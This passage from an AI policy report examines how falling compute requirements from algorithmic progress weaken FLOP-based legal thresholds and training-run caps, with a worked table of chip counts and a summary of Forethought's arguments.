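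Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has main chapters on a safety roadmap, risk reports and recommendations for the whole industry, and the safety levels that structured the 2023 version are now in an appendix. According to the policy's change log, an April 2026 amendment allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request external review of the risk reports. An outside reviewer could in principle check a claim like the one about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only if the company shares the scaling curve behind it.

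### Legal thresholds in FLOP

Laws set their thresholds in actual compute, which is easier to define and audit than effective compute. California's 2025 law on frontier AI set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Better software weakens such thresholds, because reaching the capability that worried lawmakers takes less compute each year.

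If a capability takes T FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it will take T/g^n FLOP after n years. The table starts from 10^26 FLOP and shows the requirement after three years. The last column shows how many chips a 100-day run would need if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed.

| Software gain per year | Compute needed after three years | Chips for a 100-day run |
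|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 |
| 2-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 3,600 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 FLOP | 29 |

At 3-fold a year, a large university or a small company could afford the run. At 10-fold a year, the chips would fit in a few server racks, and a regulator would be unlikely to find them.

The catch-up gain is the right measure here because the capability already exists and the question is how much compute the next developer will need to reproduce it. Savings from distillation therefore count in full if that developer has access to a teacher model's outputs. The 10-fold row may still be too pessimistic, because the savings tend to be largest soon after a capability first appears.

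A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but a threshold that falls 3-fold a year would soon apply to many small developers. Leaving it unchanged could also miss frontier models. On Kaplan's figures, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026.

#### Caps on the size of training runs

Some proposals would forbid large training runs. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement that would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. The draft would also ban research into better algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year.

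The constant-compute gain at 10^24 FLOP matters most here, because the main question is how capable a model developers can train without exceeding the cap. If gains depend on scale, this gain is smaller than the one at the frontier. With the crossing curves used earlier, the new software is worth a 100-fold increase in compute at 10^26 FLOP but only 40-fold at 10^24. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than earlier estimates implied, which weakens the case for banning research.

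The same reasoning counts against the opposite policy, which Forethought illustrates with *AI 2040*, a plan that lets training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP to 10^32 by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Larger runs make scale-dependent innovations easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by a wide margin at today's scale, so somebody would probably find it soon. Forethought therefore doubts that governments could hold software back for long while compute keeps growing.
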